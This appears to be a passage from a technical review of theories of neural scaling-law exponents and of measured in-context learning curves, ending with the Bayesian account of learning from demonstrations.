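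### Skills and facts with power-law frequencies

An older explanation attributes the power law to how often different items occur in the data. In many kinds of data, including words in text, frequency falls as a power of rank, a pattern called Zipf's law. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) showed that this is enough to produce a power-law learning curve, even for a learner that only memorises.

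In Hutter's model each example has a single feature that determines the right answer, and the learner fails only on features it has never seen. Let the feature of rank i occur with a probability proportional to i^(−(1+a)). After P examples the learner has probably seen every feature more common than 1/P, which means all those up to rank

k ∝ P^(1/(1+a))

The features beyond rank k have a total probability proportional to k^(−a), so the error is

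error ∝ k^(−a) ∝ P^(−a/(1+a))

The exponent a/(1+a) is always below 1. An exponent of 1/3 requires a = 0.5, and 0.185 requires a = 0.23.

Hutter also found that a limited number of equally common features gives an exponential curve, while frequencies that fall exponentially with rank still give a power law, with an exponent of 1. A power-law learning curve is therefore weak evidence for Zipf's law, though an exponent well below 1 is somewhat stronger evidence. Novikov obtains the same formula from a general model of how people and machines gain experience. In that model, three different mechanisms produce curves of the same shape, so the shape alone does not identify the cause.

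Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced Hutter's features with "quanta", pieces of knowledge or skill that a network either has or lacks. Each quantum takes a fixed number of examples to learn, so the data exponent remains a/(1+a). It also takes a fixed number of parameters to store, so the exponent for model size is a. For training in a single pass, they assume that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) derives a relation of this kind for a simple classifier trained with cross-entropy.

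Michaud and colleagues first built a task to match their assumptions. They trained a small network on 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. It learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rate.

Finding the quanta of a real language model was much harder. The team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change the weights in similar ways during training. Many groups were recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power of −1.24, against the −1.08 expected from the model-size exponent. The team puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so one can hardly tell from this measurement whether the model-size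 exponent is 0.08 or 0.3. Predictions of most tokens also improved at several model sizes rather than all at once, so a prediction would usually have to depend on several quanta.

The theory can face a simpler test. If the model-size exponent is a, the data exponent must be a/(1+a), which is smaller. Published fits show the reverse:

| Experiment | Model-size exponent | Data exponent this implies | Data exponent measured |
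|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla runs, refitted by Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.347 | 0.258 | 0.367 |
| Two-layer transformers on web text, Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.365 | 0.267 | 0.503 |

The mismatch is stronger evidence against the assumption that each skill takes a fixed number of examples to learn than against power-law skill frequencies. Michaud and colleagues point out that larger networks need fewer examples, which their model leaves out. The model also treats skills as independent, but the learning curve can look quite different when some skills build on others. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025), for example, describes a model in which nested rules generate the data and the learning curve is S-shaped.

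*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* gives better support for the general picture, because it finds that models learn individual tokens stepwise. But it takes the learning times from the training runs, so they do not predict an exponent in advance.

### The dimension of the data

Suppose that d numbers are enough to describe everything in a context that matters for predicting the next token. Contexts then lie on a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, and if the right prediction changes smoothly across it, a model can predict by interpolating. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, worked out the consequence for model size. A network with N parameters can divide the manifold into about N cells, each with a width s proportional to N^(−1/d). Within a cell the network draws a straight line through a curved function, which leaves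 an error proportional to s². Cross-entropy above its floor grows as the square of that error, so

L(N) − E ∝ s⁴ ∝ N^(−4/d)

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to data. With P training examples on a d-dimensional manifold, the distance between neighbouring examples also shrinks as P^(−1/d), which gives a data exponent of about 4/d. Loss falls more slowly with data when d is larger, because halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples.

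When small networks learned to imitate random networks with 2 to 19 inputs, the exponents closely matched those predicted from the measured dimension. The match did not hold for language, where Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 dimensions inside a GPT-type model, but the model-size exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan's study corresponds to 53. This does not strictly contradict the theory, since 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent and simpler functions are easier to learn. But at 90 dimensions the limit is 0.044, which is too loose to explain an exponent of 0.076. The gap is wider when the fit allows for a floor on the loss, because the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.347 corresponds to fewer than 12 dimensions.

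Some researchers use the data exponent to infer the dimension of the data. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) fits an exponent of 0.54 for models of molecules and infers that the data have few dimensions. Without a separate measurement of the dimension, this applies the theory but does not test it.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues removed power laws from the training data. They drew about 50,000 links at random between 8,192 points and generated "text" by walking from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. The points have similar frequencies, so Zipf's law does not hold. The next point depends only on the current one, and correlations decay exponentially with distance in the text. The points are separate symbols with no obvious underlying manifold.

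The loss of two-layer transformers trained on these walks still fell as a power law, which fit with about 1/24 of the mean squared error of the best exponential curve. The average data exponent was 0.75, so the transformers learned more slowly than a table of counts, which has an exponent of 1. Since nothing in the data explains an exponent below 1, the lower exponent must come from the network or its training.

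Barkeshli and colleagues then made the data gradually more like language. The data exponent was 0.55 for text generated from the word-pair frequencies of web pages, 0.47 for text generated by a one-layer transformer, 0.46 for text generated by a two-layer transformer, and about 0.5 for real web pages. The exponent for model size changed much more, from 0.98 for the word-pair text to about 0.5 for the two-layer transformer's text.

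These results rule out the claim that power-law losses require power-law data. They do not refute Cagnetta and colleagues' formula, which applies when longer contexts keep adding information. In a random walk or word-pair text, everything useful is in the last token, so the loss depends only on how quickly the model learns to use that token, and δ sets the exponent. The exponent's stability between word pairs and real web text is harder to explain with their formula, because only the web text has long-range structure. However, these experiments used only two-layer models with contexts of 50 or 100 tokens.

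### The softmax and an exponent of 1/3

If the exponent comes from the learner, one possible source is the network's last layer. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. To give one token nearly all the probability, the network has to score it far above the others.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied a single layer learning to imitate another whose output is peaked, meaning that a few options have most of the probability. Suppose that the learner's scores are already in the right proportions and only their overall scale, s, is too small. Most of the loss then comes from inputs where the top two options are close. The learner cannot tell two options apart when the gap between them is below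 about 1/s, so the share of troublesome inputs, and with it the loss, is proportional to 1/s. The slope of the loss is proportional to 1/s². Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes s at a speed proportional to this slope:

ds/dτ ∝ 1/s²

Here τ is training time, which adds up the learning rates of all the updates so far. It follows that s³ grows in proportion to τ, and

L ∝ 1/s ∝ τ^(−1/3)

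Halving the loss means doubling s, which takes eight times as much training. The corpus affects the constant factor but not the exponent, if its distributions are peaked. The law holds only while s is large but still far below its target. For flat distributions, the loss falls almost exponentially.

In simulations, Liu and colleagues found the exponent of 1/3 with and without power laws in the data, with extra layers, and in a network that classified handwritten digits. They also examined saved copies of Pythia language models from different points in training. After they subtracted a fitted floor from each model's loss, the remaining loss fell with an exponent close to 1/3. OLMo models behaved similarly.

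The mechanism only partly fits Pythia. The spread of the scores grew at about the predicted rate at first, then stopped growing, while the loss kept falling as before. Liu and colleagues think the weights were by then changing direction instead of growing. They saw the same thing in simulations with weight decay, but their derivation does not cover it. They also count the exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 from Hestness's translation models as early signs of the 1/3 exponent, although those exponents held only for models of fixed size.

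*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) also finds an exponent of 1/3 when the peaked softmax is inside the network's attention layers, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier token. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) derives the same exponent for examples with a single correct answer. In that setting, a different learning-rate schedule raises the exponent for classification error to 1/2 but slows the fall in loss. The exponent is fixed only with respect to τ, and the relation between τ and the number of tokens depends on how the developer trains the model.

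*Neural Scaling Universality*, by Liu and Gore, uses this exponent to argue that pretraining is limited by steps and not by data. In their account, the loss falls slowly because the gradients shrink as the scores grow. A curve with the exponent fixed at 1/3 fits the Chinchilla losses well, and also the Farseer losses. But Videau and colleagues fitted those losses with exponents of 0.24 and 0.16, so a good fit at 1/3 is weak support.

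Results from other data fit the claim less well. Barkeshli and colleagues also used transformers with a softmax and cross-entropy loss, and they measured exponents of 0.75 and 0.5. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.57 for a model trained on about 200 million biological cells. Liu and Gore could reply that these distributions are not peaked enough, since the loss floor for the cell data is 2.90 nats, compared with 1.69 in the original Chinchilla fit. They would have to say in advance how peaked a distribution must be to make that reply testable.

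### What would separate the theories

Consider a developer who wants to train on a new corpus, such as court records or computer code. The theories give different advice:

| Source of the exponent | Prediction for a new corpus | What the developer must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations and entropy in text | γ/(2β), different for each corpus | Token-pair counts, and the loss at each position in a trained model |
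| Frequencies of skills | a/(1+a), different for each corpus | Skill frequencies, for which no reliable method exists |
| Dimension of the data | At least about 4/d | Dimension inside a trained network |
| Softmax | 1/3 for any corpus with peaked distributions | Only the constants |

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a review, still calls structure in the data a leading hypothesis. The text-statistics formula of Cagnetta and colleagues and the softmax theory of Liu and Gore give predictions different enough to test. If one corpus had γ = 0.2 and β = 1, and another had γ = 0.5 and β = 0.8 (invented values), the formula would give exponents of 0.10 and 0.31. Halving the reducible loss would then take about 1,000 times the data on the first corpus and 9 times on the second. Under the softmax theory, it would take 8 times the data on both.

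Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right at different stages of training. Early on, a model's output is fairly flat and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the output becomes peaked and the exponent becomes 1/3. This does not match the experiments very well, because each point on Cagnetta's curves comes from a separate run tuned to reach the lowest possible loss on a given amount of text, while the Pythia curves follow single long runs. The proposed order is also a problem. If the loss were simply the sum of a term for limited text, with an exponent of 0.185, and a term for limited training, with an exponent of 1/3, the training term would shrink faster and the smaller exponent would dominate at the end. The proposal therefore works only if the data term disappears or changes form, which Liu and Gore do not derive.

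Part of the disagreement may also come from the fitting, because Cagnetta's team left out the floor and the other team included it. Refitting Cagnetta's losses with a floor would be an easy first test. When the fits use the five smallest data sizes, the exponents on TinyStories and WikiText differ, as the text-statistics theory predicts, but a difference in the reducible share of the loss could produce the same effect.

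A decisive experiment would use several corpora with widely different values of γ/(2β) and vary the number of distinct tokens and the number of updates separately. Artificial languages would help, because researchers can set γ and β independently in them. If usable context is the bottleneck, the exponent for distinct tokens will differ between corpora, and extra updates on the same text will not make up for missing text. If the softmax is the bottleneck, loss curves plotted against training time will have the same exponent on every corpus, and replacing some fresh text with repeated text will barely raise the loss while the corpus remains large and varied.

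*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) does one part of this by comparing repeated with fresh text at the same total number of training tokens. With two passes over half as much text, losses were barely higher. For a model with 59 million parameters, a second pass over about 25 billion tokens was worth 85% as much as fresh text, although a tiny error in the measured loss could put that figure anywhere from 63% to 112%. With 32 passes over 1/32 of the text, the loss was 1.4 times as high as with fresh text for the smallest model, which had 31 million parameters, and 3.8 times as high for one with 472 million. Extra training steps can therefore replace new text for a second pass, but not for 32 passes.

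## Measurements on language models: how loss falls with examples in the prompt

Researchers have measured in-context learning curves, which show how loss changes as the prompt gets longer, on ordinary documents, series of numbers and sets of worked examples. Most fall steeply at first. On documents and number series, many keep falling roughly as a power law, while on worked examples they often flatten out or rise again.

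### Loss by position in a document

In the first of these measurements, from OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, Kaplan and colleagues recorded the loss at each position in a context of 1,024 tokens. For a model of fixed size, the loss fell roughly as a power law in the position. They suggested that correlations between words may weaken with distance as a power law, or that the curve may come from the transformer and how it is trained. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* builds on the first idea, and its entropy exponent γ is fitted to a curve of this kind.

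The curve depends on the context length used in training as well as on the text. Kaplan and colleagues also trained models with contexts of only 8 tokens, and even modestly sized ones had lower loss on the very first tokens than the largest models trained with 1,024-token contexts. A model trained on long contexts has to divide its capacity among all positions, so its early losses are higher than they need to be, which by itself makes its curve steeper than the best possible one.

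Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reduced the curve to one number, the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. This in-context learning score rose abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed constant, which means that further training lowered the loss on both tokens by equal amounts. The rise coincided with the appearance of induction heads, parts of the attention layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

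The score does not determine the exponent. If loss falls with position T as E + A/T^a, a score of 0.4 nats (an invented value) fits both a = 0.2 with A = 2.4 and a = 0.5 with A = 4.1. Halving the reducible loss takes 32 times as much context in the first case and 4 times as much in the second. A better model can also have a lower score, if it predicts the 50th token much better and the 500th only slightly better. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses a score of this type but also plots the loss at every position, which shows where in the document a model has improved.

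### GPT-3 and the count of demonstrations

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI popularized a different measurement in 2020 with GPT-3. They put demonstrations in the prompt, such as solved sums or English phrases with French translations, and counted how often the model completed a new example correctly. Accuracy generally rose with the number of demonstrations, and larger models gained more from them.

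Olsson and colleagues treat loss by position as a broad measure of in-context learning and GPT-3's tests as a narrower one, and expect the two to correlate on average. However, according to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Yin and colleagues found in 2025 that the Olsson score depends strongly on induction heads but correlates poorly with performance on in-context tasks. Much of the drop in loss over a long document comes from repeated names and phrases, which a model can copy, but copying helps little with a task whose answer does not appear in the prompt.

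### When more context raises the loss

Extra context cannot hurt an ideal predictor, because it can ignore whatever is useless. Real models sometimes do worse with it. Shi and colleagues explain this by splitting the loss at context length l into the Bayes-optimal loss given l tokens and the model's gap above it, the approximation loss. They estimated the first part by giving well-trained models varying amounts of context, and found that

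C₀ + C/l^γ

describes it well on web text and other collections. The second part grows with l. In their account, a longer context has more dimensions, which slows learning as in the theory of Sharma and Kaplan.

One part falls and the other rises, so their sum has a minimum. A simplified version shows how the minimum moves. Suppose that the approximation loss after D training tokens is B·l^p/D^a, where B, p and a are positive constants. Setting the slope of the total to zero gives the best context length

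l* = (γC·D^a / pB)^(1/(γ+p))

which grows as a power of D. With more training data the approximation loss shrinks, and a longer context becomes worth its cost.

To test this, Shi and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with different context lengths on 200 million to 750 million tokens of web text, stopping each run when its validation loss began to rise. For each amount of data, increasing the context length beyond a certain point raised the loss, and that point was higher for larger data sets. Cagnetta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from word correlations, although in their theory context beyond the usable length does not raise the loss but only fails to reduce it.

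A trained model can also have a best context length. On three tasks from RULER, a set of tests for long contexts, most Qwen3 models did better as they saw more of the text, up to a point, and then did worse. Shi and colleagues varied one of these tasks by changing how often the question concerned a passage far from the end. When questions concerned distant passages more often, the best length was usually greater.

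A weakness of the estimate of the first part is that it uses a trained model in place of the ideal one. RecurrentGemma-9B had much higher losses than the study's other models at very short context lengths, so it was clearly a poor substitute there. Agreement between models is better evidence, but models with similar designs and training text could share the same shortcomings. The fitted γ therefore describes good current models and may differ from the exponent of the text itself.

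### Continuing a series of numbers

Artificial data avoids this problem because the experimenter knows the rule that produced it. In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024; a different team from the one behind the softmax theory) gave LLaMA-13b, a Llama-2 model trained on text, series of about a thousand numbers with no instructions. Some series came from random processes and others from chaotic systems, which follow exact rules but become unpredictable because they amplify tiny differences. At every step the team compared the model's probabilities for the next value with the true ones.

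For continuous quantities, they rescaled each series to lie between 1.50 and 8.50, wrote every value with three digits and separated the values with commas. The first digit divides the range into ten bins, the second divides each bin into ten smaller ones, and the third divides those into ten again. Combining the model's probabilities for each digit gives a probability distribution over the next value, without prompting the model to describe its uncertainty.

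For random processes, the measure of error was the Bhattacharyya distance between the true probabilities p and the model's probabilities q:

−ln Σ √(p·q)

This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical. When they are close, it is about a quarter of the excess cross-entropy, so both quantities fall with the same exponent. Because the floor is known to be zero, these fits avoid the uncertainty about the floor that affects fits to natural text. For deterministic systems, the team used the squared difference between the true next value and the mean of the model's distribution.

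In most of the systems, the error fell roughly as a power of the number of values in the prompt. One of these systems was the noisy logistic map, in which each value x leads to about 3.9·x·(1 − x) after a small random disturbance. The spread of the next value depends on the current one, so a good prediction needs the right width as well as the right centre. LLaMA's predictions had approximately the right width across the range, but the team had lowered its temperature to 0.7 for this check, which narrows the predicted distributions.

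The team compared these curves with those of standard methods fitted to the same series. For Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, they used a bigram model, which counts how often one state follows another. For the noisy logistic map, they used a small neural network, trained from scratch at every series length. LLaMA's curves resembled those of both methods, and on long series it did slightly better than the network. Both methods had an advantage because the bigram model assumes a Markov chain and the network assumes a bell-shaped distribution, whereas LLaMA had to find such regularities in the numbers.

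For a Markov chain with k states and n observed steps, the counting method's expected error, measured as Bhattacharyya distance, is about k(k − 1)/(8n) once each state has occurred many times. This is a power law in n with exponent 1. After 1,000 steps the distance is 0.0015 with four states and 0.009 with nine, so counting still works well with nine. LLaMA's curves, however, stopped falling much when there were nine or more states, even for the 70-billion-parameter version, although the series contained enough information for a better estimate.

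For Brownian motion, the path of a particle pushed about at random, the error levelled off after about 100 steps. The same happened with geometric Brownian motion, a common model of share prices. Liu and colleagues point out that the other systems settle into a stable distribution, so old values keep resembling new ones, whereas a Brownian path moves into ranges it has never visited. They suggest that LLaMA may therefore rely on recent values and ignore older ones on these paths.

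That would explain the plateau, but a better learner would not have one. The *changes* from step to step in Brownian motion all come from the same distribution, however far the path has wandered. A learner that worked from these changes could use the whole series to estimate their average and spread, and its error would keep falling. If this explanation is right, the plateau reflects how the model uses the series.

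### Copying can also give a power law

A falling error does not show that a model has inferred the rule behind a series. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) studied a procedure that predicts without inferring a rule. It finds the earlier stretch of the series most similar to the last few values and copies what came next. On 135 chaotic systems, its error for the next value also fell as a power of the length of the series.

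The exponent has the same geometric explanation as in the theories based on the dimension of the data. The states of a chaotic system trace out a shape called an attractor. If the attractor has dimension d, the distance from the current state to the nearest of n earlier ones shrinks as n^(−1/d), and the error shrinks with it. Across the systems, the measured exponents had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with 1/d. For squared errors, which Liu and colleagues used for deterministic systems, the exponent would be 2/d.

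Induction heads copy in much the same way, so Zhang and Gilpin think copying may account for part of what LLaMA did. It does not account for LLaMA's results on Markov chains, because one copied value cannot give the probabilities of all the possible next states. Zhang and Gilpin leave open the question of random systems like these. They tested six models built for time series, not newer language models. The copying procedure beat all six when each had 512 values, although Chronos, one of the best of the six, did better than copying on short series.

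### Functions drawn from a known distribution

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) compared language models' learning curves with those of two reference learners in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. They drew random functions from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the outputs at two inputs resemble each other, and so how smooth a typical function is. The prompt contained up to 49 input-output pairs, with random noise added to the outputs, and the model had to predict the output for a new input.

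The lower reference was Gaussian-process regression, which averages over all the functions that could have produced the pairs, weighting each function by its posterior probability. With the right kernel and noise level, it is the Bayes-optimal predictor. The upper reference was the nearest-neighbour rule, which repeats the output of the closest input seen so far.

The errors of the Qwen3 models, which had 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, generally approached the lower reference as the number of demonstrations grew, and stayed well below the upper one. The two larger models performed about equally well, and both did better than the smallest. On functions that vary over short distances, the models had lower errors than the Gaussian-process regression after a few demonstrations. No model can beat an optimal predictor on average, so either the models did better by chance or the regression was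 not quite optimal for the data.

The range between the references is also less informative than it looks, because a model could match or beat the upper reference by learning only that outputs tend to be near zero. The study gives the same variance, 0.001, for the functions and for the noise. These figures imply that always answering zero, the average of all the functions, has an expected error of 0.036. The nearest-neighbour rule, which is the upper reference, copies the noise in an old output, so its expected error never falls below 0.036. Even a predictor that knew the function exactly would have an expected error of 0.025 because of the noise, so no learner can improve on always answering zero by more than 29%.

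The team trained the 8-billion-parameter model further on smooth functions from one kernel, which brought its error on new functions down towards the Gaussian-process reference at every number of demonstrations. The original model had evidently not used all the information in the prompt, and training on similar tasks taught it to use more.

### Hundreds of demonstrations

On language tasks, accuracy usually rises quickly as demonstrations are added, then improves little. *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025) tested 1 to 20 demonstrations in random orders and found that most of the gain came from the first eight. This plateau appeared only in the averages. With any single order, accuracy did not level off at a fixed number of demonstrations, and with one demonstration, it depended heavily on which one was used.

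The benefit of later demonstrations also depends on the task. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) fitted a joint formula for training compute and context length to 12 Llama-2 models and found a larger benefit for arithmetic than for common-sense questions or translation.

Newer models accept prompts long enough for a thousand demonstrations. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) gives accuracies for Qwen2.5-72B with randomly chosen ones:

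| Task | 128 demonstrations | 1,024 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Turning requests to an assistant into code (SMCalFlow) | 38.2% | 52.7% |
| Breaking a question into steps (Break) | 36.7% | 42.1% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 61.6% | 55.1% |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 86.6% | 77.6% |

The two tasks that improved require the model to write in a special format, which demonstrations can teach. On SMCalFlow, the error fell from 61.8% to 47.3%. Two points cannot establish a power law, but if the error followed one without a floor, the in-context exponent would be 0.13, and halving the error would take about 220 times as many demonstrations. On MNLI, selecting 128 demonstrations by the paper's method raised accuracy to 77.3%, whereas using eight times as many random ones lowered it.

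Other studies found similar limits. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of four models with up to 8 billion parameters rose and then declined as demonstrations were added, and it dropped sharply beyond 900 demonstrations even in larger models. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that going from a few demonstrations to 250 or 400 did not improve results on mathematics and science questions and led to more answers in the wrong format. The demonstrations probably added little because the models had already learned how to solve such problems.

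Further training can also change this curve. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) tested how well models make predictions from tabular data. Between 8 and 512 demonstrations, OpenAI's o3-mini gained about 1.8% in accuracy, with some decline after 64, while GPT-5-mini gained about 4.7%. A model given additional pretraining for such tasks gained more than 15% over the same range and kept improving up to 1,024. A general-purpose model's plateau is therefore weak evidence that the remaining demonstrations contain nothing useful.

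### The same examples in the prompt or in the weights

Instead of putting examples in the prompt, a developer can train the model on them, which is called fine-tuning. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared the two methods on 23 difficult reasoning tasks, using Google's Gemma-2 models. They also tried a combination, fine-tuning the model on prompts that already contained demonstrations and then giving it demonstrations again at test time. The table shows average accuracy with 30 examples and with all those available, which was 150 for most tasks:

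| Model size | Prompt only: 30 / all | Fine-tuning only: 30 / all | Combination: 30 / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 37.2% / 37.6% | 27.3% / 50.7% | 55.3% / 67.5% |
| 9 billion | 57.1% / 56.6% | 52.8% / 69.7% | 68.7% / 78.7% |
| 27 billion | 64.6% / 64.2% | 62.6% / 72.6% | 72.3% / 81.8% |

With 30 examples, prompting is more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning at every model size. With the full set it is less accurate, because the extra examples raised the accuracy of fine-tuning by 10 to 23 points and did not improve prompting. If anything, these figures overstate the accuracy of prompting, since the team reported the best result from several numbers of demonstrations. The curves cross, like those of learners P and Q in the earlier invented example, so neither method is more sample-efficient at all levels of accuracy. Bornschein and colleagues estimate that combining prompting with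 fine-tuning needs between a third and a tenth as many examples for the same result.

The gap was largest on a task that pretraining had not prepared the models for. Given a string of 20 zeros and ones, the model had to state after each digit whether the running total was odd or even. With demonstrations alone, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma barely reached 2% accuracy with 300 examples, and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached about 20% with 100. Fine-tuning Gemma gave 100% accuracy with about 100 examples, and combining fine-tuning with demonstrations needed only about 30. For translating English into Kurdish, however, demonstrations alone were nearly as good as the combination. Fine-tuning slightly harmed translation from low-resource languages into English, perhaps because it disturbed skills the model already had.

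Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, wrote artificial grammars to minimize the models' prior knowledge of the task. They generated strings from these grammars and gave the same strings to 18 open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They then tested whether a model gave higher probability to new grammatical strings than to strings made ungrammatical by a single edit. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

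After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, all the models scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the most that every model could hold, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral families. Fine-tuning also scored higher in most comparisons that used the same number of examples for both methods. When the test strings came from a slightly different grammar, the two methods did about equally well.

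Fine-tuning can extract more from an example by training on it repeatedly. The median best number of passes was 7.5 for Llama-2 models and 37 for Llama-3 models. Repeating strings in the prompt made results worse, since the copies took up space that new strings could have used. When Ghosh and colleagues wrote the same grammar in tokens that rarely occur in pretraining text, performance fell far more for in-context learning than for fine-tuning, though the change would not affect an ideal learner of the grammar.

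### What a curve shows without a known optimum

If a model's loss stops falling after 2,000 tokens of context, the earlier text may contain nothing more that would help, or the model may be unable to use it. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) points out that the loss curve alone cannot distinguish these cases. Loss may also change with position for reasons unrelated to context, because the opening of a document may be inherently harder to predict than the middle. The data in that study avoid this problem by starting each document at a random point and moving the part before that point to the end.

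A falling curve also doesn't show how efficiently a model uses its examples. Qwen2.5-72B needed 1,024 demonstrations to reach 52.7% on SMCalFlow. That would be close to perfectly efficient if the best possible learner also needed about 1,000, but it would waste 95% of the data if 50 were enough. The measurements, and therefore the exponent fitted to them, are compatible with either case.

A lower loss also does not show what a model has learned. In the grammar experiments, loss fell as examples accumulated, both on correct strings and on ungrammatical strings that closely resembled them. A model can reduce its loss by learning which symbols are used and which often occur together, long before it learns the grammar. Ghosh and colleagues therefore compared correct strings with incorrect ones instead of relying on the loss.

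Natural tasks also have no single best curve, because the best learner depends on which tasks might come up. Given the list of English words with French translations, a learner that knows French and considers only translation tasks may need one pair to identify the language, while a learner that knows no French needs to see almost every word. Each could be Bayes-optimal for its own prior. Nobody can write down a pretrained model's prior, which comes from trillions of tokens of varied text.

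LLaMA was not pretrained to predict Markov chains, nor Qwen3 to predict Gaussian processes, so even when the source of the data is known, a high error could arise because pretraining suited the model to other tasks or because the model makes poor use of the examples. Separating these causes requires a model trained on the same distribution of tasks that the optimal learner assumes.

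## Mathematical results: how fast an ideal Bayesian learner improves

If tasks come from a known distribution, probability theory gives the best possible in-context learning curve. An ideal Bayesian learner achieves it by starting from that distribution, updating it after each example, and averaging its predictions over the tasks that are still possible. Its loss after n examples can fall exponentially, as 1/n, or more slowly, depending on how closely other tasks resemble the true one.

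### A prior, an update and an average

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each prompt lists English words with translations into French (probability 0.5), Spanish (0.3) or Portuguese (0.2). These probabilities are the learner's prior. Whatever the language, the expected translation appears with probability 0.9, and a word from one of the other languages with probability 0.001.

The prompt begins "sea: mar", which is correct in both Spanish and Portuguese. The learner multiplies each language's prior by the probability of the example in that language, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

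posterior(task) ∝ prior(task) × P(examples | task)

French drops to 0.001, Spanish rises to 0.60 and Portuguese to 0.40. To translate "milk", the learner averages the predictions for the three languages, weighted by the posterior:

P(answer | examples) = Σ P(answer | task) × posterior(task)

The Spanish "leche" has probability 0.54 and the Portuguese "leite" 0.36. A second pair, "bread: pan", makes Portuguese very unlikely and raises the probability of "leche" to 0.90. If "leche" is correct, the loss falls from 0.62 nats after one pair to 0.11 after two.

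Someone who knew the language from the start would also have a loss of 0.11, because translations vary. The learner's *excess loss* is its loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows the task. A trained model may do worse than this learner, and that further difference is the model's excess risk. On average,

model's loss = loss with the task known + learner's excess loss + model's excess risk

The learner is the Bayes-optimal predictor for this distribution of tasks, so no model can have a negative excess risk on average.

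### Why pretraining leads towards this predictor

We can model each training document as the result of two draws, first a task or topic and then the text. Pretraining lowers the average loss over all documents and positions. This loss is lowest when the model gives each next token its true probability given the text so far, which is the posterior average over tasks. This doesn't require giving the model a list of tasks or programming it to use Bayes' rule. Zhao describes in-context learning as "amortized" Bayesian inference, meaning the model learns a compute-intensive inference rule once, during pretraining, and reuses it on every prompt.

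This argument identifies the best predictor for the pretraining text but does not show that a real network learns it. It also does not cover prompts that differ from every training document, as lists of demonstrations often do.

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) addressed this second difficulty in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. In their model, each document has a hidden concept, such as the usual order of name, nationality and occupation in a short biography. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. A prompt consists of independent examples, such as "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", separated by a delimiter such as a line break. Biographies rarely go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable even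 under the right concept.

They proved that, as the number of examples goes to infinity, the model's most probable answer becomes the one most likely to be right, which gives the lowest possible error rate. The theorem assumes the following:

- The model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly.
- The prompt's concept is one of the pretraining concepts, and the prior gives weight to all of them.
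- Only special hidden states produce the delimiter, and no concept makes it much more likely than another does.
- Each example starts in roughly the way that text normally continues after a delimiter.
- Under the right concept, any hidden state can follow any other, and some hidden state can emit each token.
- The right concept is distinguishable from every other one.

Distinguishability requires the evidence in each example to exceed the limited amount by which the unnatural joins between examples can mislead the learner. Each token in an example provides some evidence for the right concept over a rival, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference in log-probability between the two. If the joins could mislead the learner by up to 3 nats and each token provided 0.5 nats of evidence, an example would need more than six tokens. When the condition holds, the posterior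 weight of every rival shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate.

The theorem gives no rate, so it cannot predict how many demonstrations a model needs. It also covers only the most probable answer, not the loss. If concepts vary continuously, some wrong concepts are too similar to the right one to be told apart from it. For that case, Xie and colleagues showed that the extra error that remains even with infinitely many examples is roughly inversely proportional to the length of each example. They also built an artificial data set, GINC, to test the theory.

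### Three rates of learning

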